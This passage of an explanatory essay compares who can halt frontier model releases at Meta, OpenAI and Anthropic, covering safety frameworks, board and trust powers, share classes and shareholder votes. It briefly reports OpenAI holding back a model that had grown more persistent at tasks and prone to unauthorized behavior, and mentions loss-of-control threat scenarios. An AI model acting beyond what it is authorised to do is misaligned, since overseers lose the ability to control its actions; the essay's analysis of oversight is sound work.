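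Meta replaced it in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new version covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. For each, Meta describes threat scenarios, such as an AI system helping criminals break into a typical company's network and cause large financial losses. Staff, and outside experts where Meta considers it appropriate, then test how much the model would help, first without its safeguards.

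| Risk before safeguards | What the model could do | What Meta's rules allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate or lower | Could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Deployment |
| High | Could substantially contribute to a scenario if deployed | Deployment only after tested safeguards lower the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Could substantially contribute during development, or could uniquely enable a scenario in a way that safeguards cannot prevent in the planned deployment | Further development only if catastrophic risks are acceptable; deployment only after safeguards lower the risk to moderate |

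The final assessment depends on how Meta plans to deploy the model. Filters protect only a hosted model, so the same model could pass the assessment as a hosted service but fail it if released for download. This would explain why Meta approved Muse Spark for its assistant in April and Wang ruled out an open release in May.

The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the initial risk level. One passage lets either of them approve a deployment, demand more tests or require more safeguards. Another requires the chief AI officer's approval for every deployment. The director works under the chief AI officer, so the director can object but probably cannot block a release that the chief AI officer wants.

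Wang therefore leads the lab that builds the models and also approves their release. This has some advantages, since the person in charge knows the models well and can order more safety work without asking another department. But delays also hurt his own lab's results. A reviewer who did not report to him would have less reason to interpret an ambiguous test generously.

Employees can confidentially report violations of the framework to Meta's internal governance staff, the chief AI officer and the director. A complaint that Wang had approved a model improperly would therefore go to Wang, among others.

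The framework gives the board a general role in overseeing whether Meta's products comply with rules and regulations, but it does not require the directors to approve a release. It also does not list a formal step for Zuckerberg, but he does not need one. As chief executive, he can order Wang to withhold a model, and he could replace Wang if they disagreed about publishing one.

Meta also promised to publish a report on each frontier model in a "timely manner" and to update the report promptly when a closed model becomes open. This wording did not clearly require Meta to finish the report before publishing the weights. The framework is a company policy that Meta reviews at least once a year and can rewrite.

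By October Meta was using a successor called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. When it announced Muse Spark Open, the company said it had followed this framework, but it did not name the person who approved the release.

### The directors' proposed role

In his August essay, Zuckerberg made a stronger commitment, writing that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed". He said Meta was therefore "implementing" a structure in which its "independent board of directors" would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them.

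The power to approve criteria could matter a great deal. Directors could, for example, require Meta to test every open model after trying to remove its safeguards. But their power over individual releases is unclear. Zuckerberg wrote that the board would review releases. He did not say that it would finish its review before publication, or that it could stop a model that failed. Unless both are true, the directors could not stop Meta from releasing a model's weights.

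He also did not specify who would do the reviewing. A committee of only independent directors would be somewhat freer to object than the full board, which Zuckerberg chairs, though he could still vote the committee's members out.

The board can already intervene in a release, so the proposal might matter mainly because it would make the directors look at each model and record what they saw. Shareholders could use that record in a suit under the *Caremark* duty to monitor. That risk gives the directors a reason to ask hard questions, even if they cannot easily defy Zuckerberg.

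Earlier documents gave directors a looser role. Under Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024), a board committee helped oversee compliance in several areas, including AI development. Meta's later list of directors refers to an Audit & Privacy Committee, so Meta may have since reorganized this work.

The October announcement mentions no review by directors and no criteria they had approved, so it is not evidence that the new structure was in force when Meta published Muse Spark Open. A board resolution or committee charter would be better evidence, especially if it stated what happens when the directors find that a model has failed.

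Meta also funds the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews its decisions on social media posts. Some members have proposed advising on generative AI as well. According to Quartz, it was still unclear in May 2026 whether Meta would agree.

Zuckerberg noted in his essay that the chief executives of all frontier labs have extensive authority over releases, and he urged other companies to adopt similar structures. He is right that one person can control releases without being a controlling founder, but a chief executive without a majority of the votes cannot personally replace directors who object.

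### How outside shareholders voted

Meta's headline shareholder vote results combine Zuckerberg's votes with everyone else's. Class B shares, nearly all of which Zuckerberg controls, had about 66% of the votes present at the May 2026 meeting. If all Class B votes went against a proposal, its support among Class A holders was roughly its overall support divided by 0.34.

| Proposal | Support among all votes | Estimated support among Class A votes |
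| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 30% |
| Data protection and generative AI chatbots | 6.6% | 19% |

The true figures may be slightly higher, because the shares present can include some that brokers were not allowed to vote on these proposals. Even so, neither proposal won a majority of outside votes. Both would have failed with one vote per share, so Zuckerberg's extra votes did not decide the outcome.

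Neither proposal would have given shareholders or directors power over a model release. Investors who voted against the proposals may have thought that Meta already managed its data well enough, or disliked the wording. The results are poor evidence of how they would vote on an independent safety review.

The proposal to move Meta to one vote per share also failed. Even if every Class A vote at the meeting had gone in favor, it would have received about 34% of the vote. Any result above 17% would mean that more than half of the Class A votes present had supported it.

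## OpenAI's profit cap, nonprofit board and power to halt a release

Sam Altman runs OpenAI without a block of votes like Zuckerberg's. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and a nonprofit board has overseen it ever since. The board's duty is to a charitable mission, so it could keep a profitable model off the market without having to explain how shareholders would benefit. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back in his job within days.

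### How the profit cap worked

A nonprofit cannot offer investors a share of its profits. By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars, largely for computing power, so it moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) called the new company "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees were limited partners, with a claim on profits but no right to run the business. They agreed in writing that OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, came first even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision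 to pay investors.

Each investor negotiated a cap in advance. For the first round it was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. If an investor puts in *I* with a cap of *c* times, and the stake would have returned *R* without a cap, then:

- the investor receives *R* or *cI*, whichever is smaller;
- the nonprofit receives *R* − *cI*, if that is more than zero.

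TechCrunch gave the example of someone who invests $10 million, for whom the cap matters only after the first $1 billion in returns.

| Return on $10 million without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

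Suppose OpenAI withholds a dangerous model and loses sales. If this reduces an investor's uncapped return from $800 million to $600 million, the investor loses $200 million, just as an ordinary shareholder would. If it reduces the return from $5 billion to $3 billion, the investor still receives the capped $1 billion and the nonprofit loses $2 billion. The cap therefore weakens an investor's reason to oppose caution only if the company is successful enough for returns to exceed the cap. At that point the nonprofit, which is supposed to be the cautious party, has the most money at stake.

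The power to refuse a release came from the nonprofit board's control of the company, not from the profit cap. The board would have had the same power if investors' returns had been unlimited. When Microsoft invested in July 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any of it, and would not do so if licensing went against the mission.

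### The dismissal of November 2023

By November 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Investors could not elect or remove them, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. On November 17, four of the six dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. No shareholder, partner or employee had the legal power to overrule them.

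Over the weekend Altman's supporters pressed the board to take him back, but the board appointed an outsider as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless Altman returned and the directors resigned.

Many of those employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt while Altman was out. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's thin explanation probably mattered too, and the letter alone doesn't show how much each motive counted.

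Late on November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement to reinstate Altman. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The directors had the authority to choose a chief executive but could not make employees work for that person, and if the staff had left, there would have been little of OpenAI left to govern.

Dismissing Sam Altman was a harder test of the board's power than halting a release would normally be. Employees who would quit over the loss of a popular leader might accept a three-month delay to one model. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is strong evidence that staff and a major partner can defeat a formally powerful board, but weaker evidence about what would happen if directors stopped the release of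 a dangerous model and explained why.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that OpenAI had not told the board about ChatGPT before launching it in November 2022, and that directors learned of it from Twitter. If so, the board could not have used its power to stop that release, because the directors did not know about it beforehand.

### The end of the cap

Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors had their own reasons to want a change. OpenAI had already agreed to raise the profit cap for its first investors by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled it in about four years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, then made part of a very large investment conditional on a restructuring. SoftBank had no vote on OpenAI's structure,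 but OpenAI needed the money.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit as a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The charity would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and were already reviewing its plans. They pressed for changes, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

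OpenAI completed the new structure on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. All investors now hold ordinary stock whose value can rise without limit. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the stakes at closing:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% |

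The nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. In exchange, it got a much larger ordinary stake, up from reportedly about 2% in 2023, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth more than $5 trillion.

Whether this exchange was fair depends on what the excess profits would have been worth. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. OpenAI has not published the details of the old caps or the size of the warrant, so outsiders cannot check this.

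The exchange also changed the Foundation's incentives. If withholding a model reduces OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the Foundation loses $2.6 billion, twice what Zuckerberg would lose on his Meta stock from an equal fall in Meta's value. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, warns in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the warrant could make the Foundation favor speed when caution would serve the public better. The Foundation's directors do not personally receive these gains, but they decide how to spend them, and losing $2.6 billion would mean giving up a large amount of charitable spending.

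### Shares that appoint the directors

The Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI through a special class of stock called Class N. As long as it holds this stock, only its board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the board can also remove them. SpaceX's Class B shares carry a similar right over most of that company's board, but they belong mainly to its founder rather than to a charity.

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) protects these rights by requiring the Foundation's written approval before the company changes its stated mission, sells the business or issues more Class N stock. With some exceptions, the company also needs approval to create other shares that can vote for directors.

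Other shareholders can oppose the Foundation only by voting to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's charter allows removal by a two-thirds vote of shareholders, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which would be two members of a seven-person board. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation uses its 26% to defend a director, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to go against that director, which would be impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation would also choose the replacements for any directors removed.

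However, *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. When the Foundation supervises the company, most of its directors are therefore supervising themselves. OpenAI defends this overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance.

Directors who sit on both boards owe different duties on each, and the California agreement requires them to attend yearly training on how to keep those duties separate. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that even conscientious people could do this consistently. It adds that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares would chiefly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. High-vote stock often protects founders in the same way.

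The one full exception at first was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor who sits only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI promised to have a second such director within a year. On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, it announced that it had appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later evaluated frontier models for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

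Christiano's appointment fits Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. California's wording is slightly different. It refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. Read literally, that would require one of the existing directors to leave the company's board as well. Adding a director with Christiano's expertise arguably does more for independent oversight than taking an existing director off the company's board would have.

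### The committee that can halt a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest authority to stop a release at OpenAI. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That August its job was still to make recommendations, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*. A month later Altman left the committee, Kolter became its chairman, and OpenAI gave it the power to delay a release until it was satisfied about safety, The Decoder reported.

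The 2025 agreements describe a stronger power. Under the California agreement, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit release. OpenAI's safety framework, last revised in April 2025, before these agreements, leaves the ordinary decision to the chief executive or a delegate, advised by a group of staff, but the committee can overrule that decision.

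The agreement also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the company must get the committee's approval before each release, the committee can stop a model by doing nothing, but if the committee may only object, it must do so in time. The agreement defines the right by reference to the committee's existing practice and a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain asked for it more than a year later.

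Kolter described the committee's power more mildly, telling Fortune (2025) that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI did say in September 2024 that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a reasoning model, which it went on to release.

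A later delay shows how hard it is for outsiders to detect the committee's influence. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns from the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior.

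The delay looks like a decision by management on the advice of its staff. The committee may have had a part in it, or managers may have acted early because they expected the committee to object. But neither this delay nor any other case on public record is a confirmed use of the committee's power. The delay counts against the idea that OpenAI releases every model as soon as it is finished.

The committee is limited by what it is told and by its members' ties to the company. As chairman, Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives everything its members receive. This should prevent a repeat of what Toner described, provided that managers tell the company's board about a release. When Fortune interviewed him, the committee had four members, and the other three also sat on the company's board. If nobody has left since Christiano joined, the committee has five members,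 and the three on the company's board could outvote the two who answer only to the Foundation.

Part-time directors also need help to judge a frontier model. Not For Private Gain urged the Foundation to give the committee full-time staff and its own experts. Without them, the committee would rely on test results from the company whose releases it reviews.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

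On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests, whereas directors of other public benefit corporations must balance competing interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this restriction among the state's conditions for not opposing the new structure.

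The rule gives a cautious director a strong defense, since nobody can complain that a safety decision cost the shareholders money. Its reach depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Publishing the weights of a model that can write malware clearly counts. Launching a model in March instead of June to keep up with Google might look like ordinary business, even though it leaves less time for testing. People on either side of an argument about openness can also cite the mission, because it is for AI to benefit all of humanity and does not specify whether people should be able to download it.

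The attorneys general can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties, for example by allowing a dangerous release under commercial pressure. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who here are all of humanity. OpenAI's nonprofit directors are supposed to consider harm to outsiders, such as the hospitals in the earlier example.

In practice the attorneys general are likely to act late. Senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a new mission for the company. This requirement doesn't cover model releases, so officials may learn of a dangerous model at the same time as the public.

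The agreement only partly protects the committee's authority. It commits OpenAI to keeping the committee's power to halt releases, but requires only advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.

| Who | What they can do about a release | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | Approve, delay or cancel it | The company's board can dismiss him |
| Company's board | Order managers to stop it | Its members may not hear of it in time |
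| Safety and Security Committee | Halt it, even if the model passed OpenAI's tests | Most members probably also sit on the company's board |
| Foundation's board | Replace the company's directors | Most members would be replacing themselves |
| Other shareholders | Remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year | Need a two-thirds vote, and the Foundation picks the replacements |
| Attorneys general | Take the Foundation to court | No right to advance notice of a release |

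Robert Weissman, a longtime critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The directors who dismissed Altman did try to exert control, but they failed, and most of their successors sit on both boards, so it is up to OpenAI to show that the nonprofit's control works. OpenAI could easily start by publishing what powers the committee has and how many releases it delays each year, which would not reveal trade secrets.

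### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI's policy on openness has changed more often than its structure.

| Date | Release | Structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2, in four steps from the smallest version to the largest | Nonprofit, then capped-profit company from March |
| June 2020 | GPT-3, through a paid interface | Capped-profit company |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, through ChatGPT and a paid interface | Capped-profit company |
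| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with open weights | Capped-profit company |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, held back | Foundation and PBC |

GPT-2 was a text generator that could continue a passage in fairly convincing English. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, it worked with outside researchers and looked for signs of misuse. By November it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

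Critics called the delay a publicity stunt, and the model does look harmless by today's standards. Still, OpenAI could have stopped after any step, which is the main advantage of staged release. The release began when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit and continued after investors arrived, so the new structure did not prevent the company from publishing the weights.

The real change came with GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI offered only through a paid interface, which let the company cut off abusive users and earn money. With GPT-4, it also withheld basic facts such as the model's size, citing competition and safety. Both reasons favored less openness, as they did when Meta kept Muse Spark closed, so one cannot tell from the decisions which mattered more. The nonprofit board had full formal control throughout, and openness had been one of OpenAI's founding ideals.

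In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek published R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he said not all of his colleagues agreed and open source was not the company's top priority. Two months later he announced plans for an open-weight language model, OpenAI's first since GPT-2. He postponed it in June and again in July, when he said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were out.

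OpenAI's researchers then trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible, as they assumed someone with the weights, plenty of computing power and expertise would do. They trained one version on biology problems with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. Even then the model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that had fallen short of the company's "High" risk threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it added little on hacking and only slightly more on biology.

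OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the results and agreed that the model stayed below the threshold. The company published both models on August 5, 2025, under a licence that allows commercial use.

Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open lacked this kind of test. The test has limits, though, because OpenAI itself built the model, chose the attacks and wanted to publish. It also covered only what OpenAI's team could manage in the summer of 2025, and attackers can keep improving their methods for years.

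The delay also illustrates how the power to halt a release ordinarily works at OpenAI. The chief executive announced the model, postponed it twice and then released it, and he and his staff gave the public reasons. The Safety and Security Committee already had the power to delay releases, but OpenAI did not publicly credit it with either postponement.

Microsoft may also have had some influence over openness. When the two companies revised their partnership in October 2025, they announced that OpenAI could now release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which they did not publish. The word "now" suggests that the earlier contract had restricted such releases, perhaps to protect what Microsoft had paid for. Under the old partnership, Microsoft's rights excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.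 Not For Private Gain points out that this exclusion is gone, so such a system can no longer be kept out of commercial hands altogether.

### Musk's lawsuit and the delayed listing

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, puts his claim at $150 billion. In May 2026 a federal jury found that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

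The ruling removed the most direct threat to OpenAI's new structure. The court ruled on timing, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its donors by taking investors' money. Musk was an awkward advocate for the nonprofit because his own company competes with OpenAI. The attorneys general remain best placed to enforce the nonprofit's mission.

Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reports that the company was valued at $852 billion and was still losing money. OpenAI wrote that it might wait, because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

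OpenAI has since ruled out listing in 2026. At the end of June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September Altman gave a different reason, saying the company had much to do on safety and alignment, and on how industry and governments could work together (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that he called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Both reasons could be true, and a delay is easier to accept if the company also expects a better price.

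A listing alone would not end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation would still appoint the directors through its Class N shares. But it would dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake. If OpenAI issued 10% more shares, for example, a 26% stake would fall to 23.6%, and removing a director over the Foundation's objection would require about 87% of the other votes, down from about 90%.

The larger effect might be on the people who undid the board's decision in 2023. Employees of a listed company can see within minutes how a halted release affects their savings, and can sell their shares without waiting for a special sale. Being able to sell might make them less desperate to reverse the decision, or watching the price fall might make them angrier. The Foundation's directors would face that pressure with the same legal powers as before, unless they chose to give up the Class N shares,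 which the California agreement lets them do.

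## Anthropic's trust-elected board and founders' voting share

The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints OpenAI's directors. Anthropic splits that power between two bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

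The trust dates from 2023, but the founders received their 50.1% voting share when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 each on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed two days later at 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion of stock.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus filed the day before pricing, describes five classes of common stock.

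| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company, which has the only share | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
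| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the general votes. The founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg, or roughly a tenth of the company in all. Those shares bring their total to at least 55% of the general votes.

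Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this stock, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% from Class F. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still take part in voting the Class F share. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two agreements that permanently give chief executive Dario Amodei the votes of charities that own Anthropic stock, so he may also control the votes from some of the donated stock.

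By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, founders with such a small stake lose little money by following their own convictions, whether cautious or reckless. If withholding a model cost Anthropic $10 billion, the founders would bear about $1 billion of the loss today and $200 million after their donations.

Anthropic's Class N shares let Amazon and Google own large stakes without votes, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares, which appoint that company's directors. Anthropic's shares generally convert to Class A if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, and the conversion dilutes other Class A holders but not Founder LLC. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price, into its own Public Benefit Fund.

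Class E stock gives employees a vote but no money. Rijo reports that holders lose the stock if they go to work for a rival.

### The trust's majority on the board

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it promised that the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

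Anthropic announced on April 14, 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of its board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered only "Kinda" in a review of whether the company had kept its promise.

The trust's directors held their majority only briefly. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who read the company's charter. The trustees had not replaced him by October 7.

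| Who elected the director | Directors on October 7, 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one empty seat |
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred shareholders, who were earlier investors | Yasmin Razavi |

With the seat empty, each side had three directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he and the other two directors on his side could have outvoted the trust's three. The trustees could have prevented this at any time by filling the seat.

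Anthropic planned to change its charter again for the listing. Under the prospectus, the trust gets a majority of the "authorized" seats, which include empty ones, so it can still lose its majority of sitting directors if it is slow to appoint them. If the board keeps seven seats, the founders have enough votes to choose the other three directors.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, so Anthropic can skip some of the usual rules on independent directors. The trust may also count as a controlling shareholder under Delaware law, which defines the term to include anyone with the right to choose most of a board. In that case, the trustees could owe duties to shareholders when they use their power over directors.

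### How trustees are chosen and what they can do

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees themselves. Neither the founders nor investors vote on them, although loops cautions that the trust agreement might contain further rules on selection. This keeps shareholders from packing the trust, but it also means nobody outside it can vote out a trustee who does the job badly.

At the time of the October filing, four of the five seats had trustees:

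- **Neil "Buddy" Shah**, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- **Richard Fontaine** heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank.
- **Ben Bernanke** is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July.
- **Christopher Stubbs** is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported his appointment in October.

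The prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is supposed to have, yet none of the four trustees built a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees with these backgrounds may be good at judging a chief executive's honesty or a national security risk, but they would probably need outside help to judge whether a test of a new model was strong enough.

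The trustees have no financial reason to approve a release. If withholding a model reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion, the trust would lose nothing, whereas the OpenAI Foundation would lose $2.6 billion from an equal fall at OpenAI. But because the trustees lose no money from a delay, they might be too quick to demand one.

The trust's formal powers over a release are indirect. It can elect directors to Anthropic's board and remove those it elected, and it has a right to advance notice of certain major actions. It has no say in daily management or strategy, and its Class T share carries no vote on other shareholder business.

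The notice right covers the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. Publishing a model's weights might count as a transfer. Selling access to a model on Anthropic's own servers, which is how the company normally releases Claude, probably would not.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave trustees a second source of information. Under the version in force until February 2026, the chief executive and another senior official decided whether a model with dangerous abilities was safe enough to deploy. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead, but they did not need the trustees' approval.

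Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. This is true of the directors the trust elects, but the charter that loops read gave the trustees themselves only a right to notice and a veto over any conversion of their own share into ordinary stock.

Trustees can also speak publicly. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust. An objection there would embarrass the company, but it might appear months after the model's release.

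### When the founders disagree

Founder LLC normally casts the whole Class F vote the way a majority of the founders want, which takes four of the seven. If there is no majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

Suppose shareholders are voting on a merger, and 60% of Class A votes are in favor.

| Founders' position | Share of all votes in favor | Result |
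| --- | --- | --- |
| At least four in favor | 80.0% | Passes |
| At least four against | 29.9% | Fails |
| No majority either way | 60.0% | Passes |

Public investors can decide a vote only when the founders disagree. A founder who abstains from a close vote could leave the decision to investors, and might do so deliberately if they seemed likely to vote the way the founder wanted.

Under this rule, no single founder can direct Founder LLC's votes the way Mark Zuckerberg can direct his at Meta. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, need at least two of the other five founders to agree with them.

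Shareholders don't vote on model releases, so a disagreement about one would not usually reach Founder LLC. If five founders thought a model too dangerous and Dario Amodei wanted to launch it, the five could not use the Class F share to stop him. They could elect different people to the seats the trust does not fill, but the trust's directors would still be the majority.

### When most of the founders have left

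The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, so at least five would have to leave. According to Lichtenberg, the rule counts only the original seven, so the remaining founders could not preserve the share by recruiting new members.

This sunset clause depends on departures and has no fixed date. The founders could keep control for decades, and that control could become more concentrated as some of them leave. If three remained and decisions needed a majority of them, any two, such as the Amodeis, could direct 50.1% of the votes.

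Once the share disappears, Class A holders have all the general votes and can elect the directors the trust does not choose. The trust keeps its majority of the board because the Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

That would be a large change for a body with no role in daily management. The trustees would still act through directors, but those directors would no longer face founders with a majority of the votes. The main opposition would come from public investors, who would have more reason than the founders to complain about lost sales.

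### When the founders oppose the trust

If the founders want to launch a model that the trustees consider too dangerous, the trustees can ask the directors they elected to stop it. Those directors owe their duties to the company and do not have to comply. If they refuse, the trustees can replace them with people who will order a halt or dismiss the chief executive.

The founders could not prevent this in an ordinary vote, because only Class T shareholders can elect and remove those directors. Their best defense would be to change the trust.

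When Anthropic created the trust, it allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Earlier accounts put the threshold at 85%. If 85% of all votes were still the requirement, the Class F share would supply 50.1 percentage points, and the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes to reach the threshold.

The 85% figure does not appear to describe the current arrangement. In the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found no rule that lets shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such rule had to be in the separate trust agreement. Rijo reports that in October Anthropic filed that agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

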